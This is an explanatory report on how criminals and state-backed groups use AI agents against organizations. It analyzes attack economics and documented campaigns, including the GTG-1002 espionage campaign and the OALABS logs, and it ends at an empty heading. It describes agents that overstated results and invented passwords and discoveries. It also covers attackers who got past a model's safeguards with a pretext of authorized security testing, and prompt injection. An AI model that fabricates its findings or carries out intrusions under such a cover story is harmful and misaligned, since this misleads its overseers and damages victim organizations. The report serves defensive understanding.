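# How adversaries use AI agents against organizations: scale, leverage and ambiguity

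## What an AI agent is and what it offers an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, acting on computer systems as well as writing text. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Criminals and state-backed hackers use agents to break into organizations, defraud them and search through stolen data. Most of the techniques are old, and the main change is in how much human work an attack takes. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the urgent problem as a mundane one, in which AI makes existing attack methods faster.

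### How an agent works

The field has no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading AI companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a more mechanical definition that is easier to apply to attacks. It describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans the next step, the surrounding software carries out that step with a tool, and the result returns to the model as input for the next pass through the loop. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

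The tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a database. Memory is usually a set of notes that the agent saves and later reads, because a model on its own retains nothing between sessions. The software that runs the loop can also require a person to approve an action.

A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and waits for the user. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, gives the example of building a website, where the older kind of AI drafts the code and an agent also registers the domain and sets up the hosting. A script acts too, but it only follows steps that a programmer set in advance. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from autonomy, which involves decisions in changing conditions. Talos, the threat research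 group of the networking company Cisco, adds that an agent checks its results and tries another approach after an error. This helps an intruder because every company's network is different, and a script usually stops when it meets an unexpected system.

Unlike scripts, agents also fabricate answers and lose track of long tasks, and Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound over every later step. Agents do best where a machine can check the outcome immediately, as in programming. Much of an intrusion is work of this kind, such as testing whether a password opens an account.

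### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. A widely used version from the defense company Lockheed Martin has seven, but five are enough here. First, the attacker finds a target, which means learning what systems an organization runs and who works there. Second, the attacker gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. This often gives access only to a minor account or machine, so the third stage is to move toward the systems that hold something of value. The fourth is to take data. The fifth, which a spy can skip, is to make money from the data through ransom, fraud or sale.

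In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the seven-stage version to look for the stages where AI would save attackers the most effort. They argue that a few labor-intensive stages used to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups. For example, an expert can take months to find a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has a fix. If AI makes these stages easy, other groups could carry out complex attacks too, even if AI doesn't help with the remaining stages.

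### Scale, leverage and ambiguity

Scale means attacking more targets, or attacking them faster, without a matching rise in human work. A harmless example is an office manager asking 400 suppliers for missing paperwork. A mail merge would send them all the same letter, but an agent can open each supplier's file, check which form is missing and write a letter asking for it. Instructing the agent to write 400 letters takes the manager about as much effort as instructing it to write four.

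Leverage means getting a large effect from one point of access, often through permissions that an organization has already granted. Suppose a firm lets a scheduling agent edit every employee's calendar. A junior employee who carelessly asks it to clear Friday could delete the whole firm's Friday meetings, even though that employee's own account can change only one calendar. Recorded Future notes that agents need broad permissions across many applications to be useful, and that they can send emails, delete files or authorize payments. An attacker who gains control of such an agent can use those permissions. One way to gain control is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as instructions.

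Ambiguity is doubt about who was behind an action and whether a person intended it. Suppose a shared folder is empty, and the log shows that the filing agent deleted its contents. A colleague may have asked for that, or may have asked the agent to remove duplicates and it deleted too much. The log may look the same either way. Cisco Talos warns that an agent can destroy or expose data by accident while still completing its task. If an intruder could also be responsible, investigators have to determine whether there was an attack at all before they can attempt attribution, which means finding out which person, group or state was behind it.

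### When an attack pays

An attack for money is worth attempting when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the target would yield and C is the cost of the attempt. The cost has to include everything from finding the victim to turning stolen access into cash, and the successes have to pay for the failures.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, used this kind of reasoning to explain why only a small fraction of the close to two billion people then online seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. It separated attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of victims from attacks that need work on each one. Threatpost's report of Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), explained that ten million fraudulent emails cost hardly more to send than five million.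 The sender may as well write to everyone. An attacker who studies each victim has to repeat the work every time, so they reach far fewer people and can compete only by choosing victims who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible from outside. Everyone else is safe from such attacks because the return wouldn't justify the effort.

Lower costs make smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose, to use invented figures, that researching and approaching one company takes a skilled person two days, costs $1,000 and works one time in fifty. The company must then be worth more than $50,000 to the attacker, which rules out most dental practices. If an agent does the same work equally well for $10, the threshold drops to $500. Even if the agent succeeds only one time in 250, the threshold is just $2,500. Unreliability therefore protects victims less than one might hope. Carlini, Nasr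 and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims, a problem Herley discusses at length in a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. Such a sign is hard to find. For comparison, a mammogram flags women who have cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who do not. But the success rate an attacker needs is the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success (C/V). If agents made each attempt a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would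 need to be only five times as common.

Carlini and colleagues write that attackers have had to choose between depth and breadth. An attacker could put great effort into one bank or little effort into millions of people, but almost never both. They expect language models to remove this choice and attackers to turn to obscure software. Attackers have mostly left such software alone because a program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier.

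The early evidence on how far costs had fallen comes from tests and estimates. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 study of fraudulent email, estimated that automating research on victims would cut the time needed for a targeted message to nearly that of a mass mailing. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $4.19 per attempt in tests and succeeded 42.7% of the time, or $9.81 per success, against roughly $80 for a human analyst. The paper describes these figures as rough estimates. Carlini and colleagues tested the later stages of an attack, using half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron as a stand-in for stolen data. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct, but it cost only $1.50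 to run, while even the cheapest models cost $60 to $100 in 2025. Test prices leave out many of the expenses a criminal would have, and figures from a real campaign are available only from autumn 2026.

Herley's point that access is not the same as money limits this argument. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords needed intermediaries to pass the money on, and recruiting those intermediaries was the bottleneck. An agent that breaks in for ten dollars doesn't remove that bottleneck unless it also helps turn access into money. The Enron test matters here because the model could pick out private information that a particular victim might pay to keep quiet.

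Defenders also affect p. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models the chance of success as depending on what both sides spend, but predicts that AI will raise attackers' returns and open up targets that were once too costly to attack. Herley listed visibility as a drawback of mass attacks, because anything that reaches millions of people also alerts defenders. Agents may weaken that protection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that they will vary their methods from victim to victim, while many defenses look for patterns already seen elsewhere.

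The formula is also of little use for spies, who do not count their returns in dollars. Carlini and colleagues doubted in May 2025 that then-current models would help states much, since states already had the resources they needed. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which an agent had done most of the work, which suggests that governments also value saving labor.

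### How much the human does

Attacks reported as "AI attacks" differ widely in how much the AI does itself, and can be divided into three degrees. At the lowest, the AI advises by answering questions or writing code, and a person does everything that touches the victim's systems. At the second, the AI acts under direction, carrying out steps itself while a person chooses targets, approves actions or corrects mistakes. At the highest, the AI runs unattended, and no person directs or approves the steps between the start and the result. Even an unattended agent has an operator, the person or group that started it and gave it its goal.

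Agents that act under direction vary in how much a person is involved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who sets limits in advance and supervises, and traces most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion between the two. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, uses "AI-orchestrated" both for an agent that drives a whole operation and for one that takes over after a person has broken in, so the label alone does not show that an attack ran unattended.

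Advice is still the most common degree of AI involvement in published cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The ledger's labels may not match the definitions above in every case. Still, the 25 autonomous attacks mark a fast change. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end.

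### Grades of evidence, and who can see what

An attack pattern is documented if someone with direct evidence has reported its use against a real organization. It is demonstrated if it has worked in a controlled test but nobody has reported attackers using it. It is speculative if someone has argued that it could work, but no test or reported case supports the argument. The state-sponsored campaign of November 2025 is documented. The Enron experiment, on its own, is a demonstration. Cisco Talos was speculating when it described an agent that sits inside a victim's network, runs on its own model and contacts its operator only when the job is done.

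Direct evidence comes from a few sources, each with its own gaps. Model providers can see what people ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after a break-in. But a provider may never learn whether the malware reached a victim, and it cannot see work that an attacker does by hand, with another company's model, or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The low figure for movement inside networks may partly reflect this unseen work. The sample was also selective, since it included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

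Incident responders, the specialists whom organizations call in after a break-in, can examine the victim's systems and reconstruct what the intruder touched and when. They have more difficulty telling whether a person or an agent carried out the attack, and often have to infer it from traces such as the style of the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such sources can rarely be used to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because recorded attacks may increase only because detection has improved.

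Researchers sometimes find a server that an attacker has left exposed on the internet, with tools, logs or instructions to the agent still on it. The server can show both the instructions and the results, while providers and responders usually don't have both. But attackers who leave a server exposed are careless, and may not be typical.

Providers and security companies also have products to sell, and outsiders can seldom check their reports against a second source. Of the 289 attacks in the ledger, 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, 201 were reported by one, and 31 were known only through an incident database.

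## Up to November 2025: from forecasts to the first campaigns run largely by agents

### Forecasts and early tests, 2018 to early 2025

Researchers expected AI to make attacks cheaper before there were AI agents. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. They called an AI system efficient if it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it complete the task many more times. They argued that efficiency would let more people carry out a given attack, that scalability would let attackers who were already capable of it strike more often, and that some targets that had never been worth the effort would therefore become worth attacking.

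They also expected attacks to become harder to trace to a person. Their example was an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon to avoid being at the scene. They considered only people and organizations that set out to cause harm, so they did not address doubt about whether anyone intended it.

Two of their brief predictions about crime came close to what happened in 2025. They suggested that criminals would use machine learning to estimate victims' wealth and willingness to pay, and would automate the dialogue with ransomware victims. A longer fictional scenario was less accurate. In it, ransomware follows the old model of mass attacks and demands the same €300 from tens of millions of people, whereas the extortionist of 2025 had an agent work out a separate price for each victim.

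Academic tests of hacking agents began in 2024. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, from the University of Illinois, tested agents on 15 flaws in isolated test websites, with five ten-minute attempts at each flaw. The agent running on GPT-4 exploited 11 of them without knowing the flaw in advance. The agent running on the older GPT-3.5 exploited one, and those running on eight open-weight models exploited none. The researchers then tried the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that stored no personal information. Comparing the two success rates may overstate how much harder the real sites were to hack, since nobody knows how many of them had a flaw to find.

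In April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws that were already public but that many system owners had not yet fixed. The agent exploited 13 of them when it had the public description of each flaw, and only one when it did not. At that time, an agent could help an attacker strike before victims installed a fix, but it was little use for finding zero-days, which are flaws not yet known to those who could fix them. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so these numbers are now only of historical interest.

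Attackers were doing less than the tests suggested they could. In January 2025 Google published an analysis of how they used its Gemini chatbot. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the company found state-backed groups from more than 20 nations misusing Gemini, but no new techniques. Anvilogic's *Google Unveils State-Sponsored Hackers' AI Experiments on Gemini* (2025) quotes Google's summary that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities."

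Google revised that assessment on November 5, 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malicious programs with new AI features. Google had observed three of them in real operations and considered the other two experimental. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had used one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program asked a language model for commands and ran them without any check. It sent the results to the attackers but not back to the model, so it lacked the loop that makes a system an agent. By then, Anthropic had already reported a criminal who was using an AI agent.

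### One extortionist and 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal the company tracks as GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs and run commands on a computer. Anthropic described the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations within about a month, which leaves open how badly each was harmed. The Japan Times (2025) listed government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the organizations.

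The operator gave the agent standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones. It then helped steal passwords, move through the breached networks and copy data. The operator chose victims mainly because the scans had found a way into their systems.

The agent's part in the extortion was more unusual. It analyzed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes, which cited the victim's exact financial figures, number of employees and industry regulations. The operator threatened to publish the data the agent had copied, instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. For each victim, the agent also drew up other ways to profit,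 such as selling the data to criminals or blackmailing individuals who appeared in it.

This changes one part of Herley's argument, that targeted attackers need victims whose value is visible from outside. GTG-2002 could break in first and then learn what a victim was worth from the victim's own accounts. Before agents, that would have meant paying people to read the files of 17 organizations, most of which might have been poor prospects. The Enron test by Carlini and colleagues demonstrated something similar in May 2025, three months before the practice was documented.

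Anthropic reported demands but no payments in this case, so there is no way to tell whether the method made money or whether the agent set its prices well. Victims could still refuse to pay, and the operator still had to collect the money.

Anthropic has given two rather different accounts of how independently the agent acted in this case. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" during the same operation. The August report fits the later description better. According to that report, the agent made tactical and strategic decisions but also gave "real-time assistance" to a person during live break-ins. In the terms used here, the agent acted under direction.

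Almost all public information about GTG-2002 comes from Anthropic. The ransom note and attack summaries in its report are simulated examples, and the company shared the technical traces of the operation only with selected partners.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, although the company's September 2026 report calls the campaign only "suspected state-sponsored". The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but named no victims. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic,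 added that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The attackers had built software around Claude Code that connected it to widely available security tools and let it work on several targets at once. They told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defenses. This pretext, along with other steps to hide the purpose of the work, got them past Claude's training against harmful requests for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organizations.

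Work passed back and forth between the agent and its operators in every stage.

| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Surveyed the systems of several organizations in parallel | Chose the organizations |
| Get in | Looked for flaws, prepared an attack and reported its findings | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Move through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorized the use of stolen passwords, especially on sensitive systems |
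| Take data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Follow up | Kept written records throughout | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic gave two examples of how the work was divided. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and human review took five to 20 minutes. In a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single organization, because operators started each one by entering a target. Across 30 targets, that comes to 180 decisions at most, and probably far fewer, since most of the attacks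 failed.

People therefore directed the agent in this case too, although they intervened much less often than with GTG-2002. Anthropic called it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The word "largely" matters, because claims of a campaign with no human approvals at all came only in the autumn of 2026. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) describes the operation more exactly in its title, as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

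The agent was also unreliable. Anthropic found that it frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. How serious the obstacle is depends on the kind of error. A false password does little harm, because the attacker can try it and see at once that it fails. If the agent labels a public document as secret, only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice, and a spy agency that misses the error may act on it. The agent was therefore least dependable at judging the value of intelligence, the task the operators delegated to it most fully.

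### What "80 to 90%" measures

Most news reports repeated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic and its staff have given different accounts of what this figure measures. The full report applies it to "tactical operations" and puts the human share at 10 to 20% "of total effort", while the shorter account applies it to "the campaign". Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that it was a share of the human tasks an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The differences matter because an attack on 30 organizations involves a good deal besides tactical operations.

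Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but gave no formula. Counting actions would put the agent's share above 99%, since the operation made thousands of requests at its peak, compared with half a dozen human decisions. Counting hours would also give a higher share than the published one. In Anthropic's two examples, human review took about 3 to 5% of the total time, if one compares the low estimates with each other and the high ones with each other. The published range must therefore involve some judgment about how much each kind of work counts, and it is best read as an estimate by an expert who had seen the logs.

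The estimate also leaves out a lot of human work because it is based only on activity during the attacks. It doesn't count anything the attackers did without Claude either. Before the agent could do anything, people had to write the software, set up servers and connect the tools. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said, "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework." That work didn't have to be repeated for each target, so its share of the total effort shrinks as targets are added.

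It is harder to estimate how long people spent checking results. Anthropic's examples suggest that review took a few minutes, but Anthropic also reported that all results had to be validated carefully because the agent made errors. Both can be true if most results were easy to test. If not, either the checking took longer than the examples suggest or the attackers accepted many errors. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable the agent's output was.

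Some of the apparent autonomy may also have come from ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that the software around the agent tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions, all of which a conventional program can do. The agent's distinctive contribution was interpreting an unfamiliar network and deciding what to try there, but a count of requests does not separate this from routine steps.

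The pace of the attack is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Anthropic's shorter account originally claimed "thousands of requests per second", but the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person typing, so it still shows that software was issuing the requests. But ordinary scanning tools have run unattended at much higher speeds for decades. Anthropic's one further piece of evidence was that the model took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material itself rather than merely explaining things to a human.

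Klein also said Anthropic thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without the agent. This too is the company's estimate, and it came without a figure for how many people GTG-1002 actually used. But it is more useful for judging scale than a percentage of "tactical work", because the number of people an attack requires determines how many organizations a group can attack. If the agent does nine-tenths of the labor and the rest requires expertise that few people have, the number of experts in the group still limits how many organizations it can attack.

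### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers objected within days, mostly to what Anthropic had left out. Companies that report a break-in normally publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files. Other organizations use these traces to check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont concluded that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic also did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

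Klein replied in CyberScoop's article that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. His reply answers the charge that the company kept the evidence to itself, but the sharing does not help organizations outside those agreements or let outside researchers check the account.

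The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published five weeks earlier about a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity released indicators along with its findings. It had high confidence that the group used language models, but it inferred this from a combination of clues, including the campaigns' tempo and variety and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had direct records of the AI's activity but published none of them.

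Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The report warns about what Claude can do for attackers and recommends AI, including Claude, for defense. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta offered open models of its own, so LeCun also had an interest in the outcome. The Stack noted that in 2024 an Anthropic security executive had promoted a model's ability to find software flaws with an example that the model appeared to have invented.

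These are good reasons to discount the report's adjectives but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign took place, because several of the details reflect badly on Anthropic. The company admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards with a cover story, that some of the break-ins had succeeded before it stopped them, and that its model had made things up. It could have left out the last admission if it had wanted only to advertise. The details most open to suspicion are those that flatter the product and would be hard for outsiders to check, especially the percentage.

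Another objection was that the attackers had done nothing new. They relied on open-source tools that defenders already know how to detect, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compared the advance to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit in use for decades. Anthropic agreed that the tools were common, but argued that the attackers' skill lay in coordinating them and that this would make the approach easy for others to copy. Guru and colleagues later partly supported this view. They counted 30 attack techniques in GTG-1002's activity. Several accounts they rated low risk had used more, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had the agent link the techniques together. Because Anthropic designed the score, this result clarifies its position but does not test it independently.

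The comparison with Metasploit is fair for the danger of any single attack, because an organization that could detect a person using these tools could probably detect an agent using them. It is less convincing for scale, because Metasploit still requires someone who knows which of its functions to use on a particular network, and it does not read and sort the contents of a stolen database.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the agent could have worked so well. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Part of the answer is that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, which doesn't mean it succeeded 80 to 90% of the time. Anthropic's report also describes "acid trips", since the agent invented passwords and discoveries. Defenders had got similar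 results by then. CyberScoop noted that an AI system from the startup XBOW had reached the top of the rankings at HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. Researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack in a test.

The low success rate is harder to interpret. Ars Technica asked how useful it was to save human effort if only a few attacks in 30 succeeded, and whether people would have done better. A low rate need not matter to an attacker whose attempts take little effort, and a spy may consider access to a single government ministry worth 29 failures. Nobody can say whether people would have done better, because no human team attacked the same targets for comparison. Some early reports obscured the low rate. CyberScoop's article, for example, opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organizations, when it had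 breached only a few of the roughly 30 it targeted.

### Later evidence

Within a year, Anthropic changed its practice and included indicators of compromise in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded the report, though it still gave no overall figures for misuse. But it covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so it does not supply the missing evidence about GTG-1002. SC Media had listed the kinds of corroboration that researchers usually look for after a claim of this size, including indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies. The congressional committee's letters and MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a standard catalog of attacks,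 do not provide such corroboration because both rely on Anthropic's account.

Later events bear more directly on whether such a campaign was plausible. The September 2026 report states that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that free software now reproduces much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build. If so, attackers can now skip much of what was the most labor-intensive part of the 2025 campaign.

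Other observers saw less use of autonomous agents at first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development in the last quarter of 2025, just after the campaign. GTG-1002 was probably far ahead of most attackers at that time, although Google's assessment may have missed work that attackers did with Claude. In the first half of 2026, Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) recorded one intrusion in which an AI agent did reconnaissance and moved through the network by itself.

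## January to August 2026: lone and low-skilled attackers take up agents

One extortionist and one suspected state group carried out the best-documented agent attacks of 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, ransomware criminals, university students, a political activist and at least one apparent beginner used agents and other AI tools. Researchers disagreed about whether AI was giving unskilled people new abilities or mainly speeding up people who already knew how to break into networks.

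Brundage and colleagues expected both effects in 2018. Much of the evidence comes from servers that attackers left exposed or lost control of. Investigators can't tell from the logs what a person would have managed without AI, so they have to judge skill from the attacker's questions and mistakes.

### More than 600 firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. These devices, made by Fortinet, are firewalls between an organization's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing division, attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. Amazon's researchers found the attacker's server, which held attack plans, software and victims' data, all unencrypted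 and publicly accessible.

The attackers got in where an organization had left a device's controls reachable from the internet and protected by only a weak password. They didn't exploit any flaw in the devices. Criminals have run automated searches for such devices for years, so AI was probably not essential to this step. It contributed more to the later steps, in which the attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write programs that sorted the stolen settings and passwords, to plan attacks and to suggest what to do inside a victim's network. Amazon's researchers thought that the amount and variety of the software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

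Inside the networks, the attackers were much less effective. They took complete password databases from some organizations and targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often do before they lock a victim's files, but AWS did not report any ransomware. In their own notes, the attackers recorded repeated failures against systems that were up to date or unusual. When an attack failed, they could not fix it or think of another, and they moved on to an easier target.

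AI therefore helped these attackers reach many organizations without making them much better at attacking any one of them. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some of the devices belonged to the same organization. The case is only indirect evidence about agents, because the AI mostly wrote plans and programs that people then ran. This counts as giving advice, the lowest of the three degrees of involvement.

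### Fourteen companies and vague instructions

Stronger evidence for agents replacing skill appeared in June. An attacker had taken over a server and was using it for further break-ins. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files and gave them to a group of malware analysts. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

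The attacker often gave only vague instructions to look into a target. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the agent itself looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and collected passwords and data. After each success it wrote a report that estimated the stolen data's value in dollars. The AI acted directly on the victims' systems, as it had for the extortionist GTG-2002 a year earlier.

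OALABS concluded that the attacker did not need to be an expert, and that the agent supplied technical ability he seemed to lack. The OALABS logs establish that an agent can carry out most of the technical work of a break-in without detailed guidance, but they are weaker evidence that this attacker could not have done the work himself. He was careless enough that the researchers identified him partly through a résumé he had asked the agent to edit, but skilled people can be careless too. They can also give short instructions. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August study of attackers' AI logs, describes an experienced bulk-email operator whose instructions were sometimes as brief as "u do it".

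He also seems to have repeatedly stolen other people's agents. A web developer had been using this copy of Claude Code for months before the attacker copied the developer's whole server, so its history began with harmless website work. A provider reviewing such an account might think the developer had taken up security testing.

The two agents refused his requests only ten times in over 1,000 sessions, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Until then, his requests had looked much like those legitimate testers make every day. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything. As with GTG-2002, easy access did not solve the problem Herley had identified of turning access into money.

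### The Mexican government breaches

The largest reported theft of the period took place in Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found an intruder's conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. It concluded that the intruder had broken into nine government bodies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026) reported that the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so that figure can't be a count of living taxpayers.

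Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's figures for the intrusion. More than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which the intruder gave to Claude. The intruder wrote roughly one prompt for every five commands, directing the agent far more closely than the operators of GTG-1002 had.

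The intruder was probably not a beginner. According to Gambit, the intruder breached several of the victims by manual methods (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). AI's clearest contribution was specialized knowledge. In January the intruder got into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey and asked Claude to survey it. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment and a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no interest in such equipment. Claude then tried a long list of passwords on the server, but none worked.

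*AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped Gambit investigate, found no sign that the intruder knew much about industrial systems. It found no new techniques, only known ones that the AI applied quickly. So a person who was competent at breaking into office networks made some progress in attacking industrial systems, though not enough to succeed.

Several of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute and the state of Jalisco also denied being breached. The water utility's denial covers only the second half of 2025, but Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026.

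Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. This supports Gambit's description of how the intruder used Claude but does not establish how much data the intruder took from each agency. OpenAI said its models had refused the intruder's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports on stolen data unless OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognized as violations. Gambit also had an interest in attention, since it published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos examined more than 350 of the intruder's files, but its analysis focused on the water utility.

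### Seven companies and many failed commands

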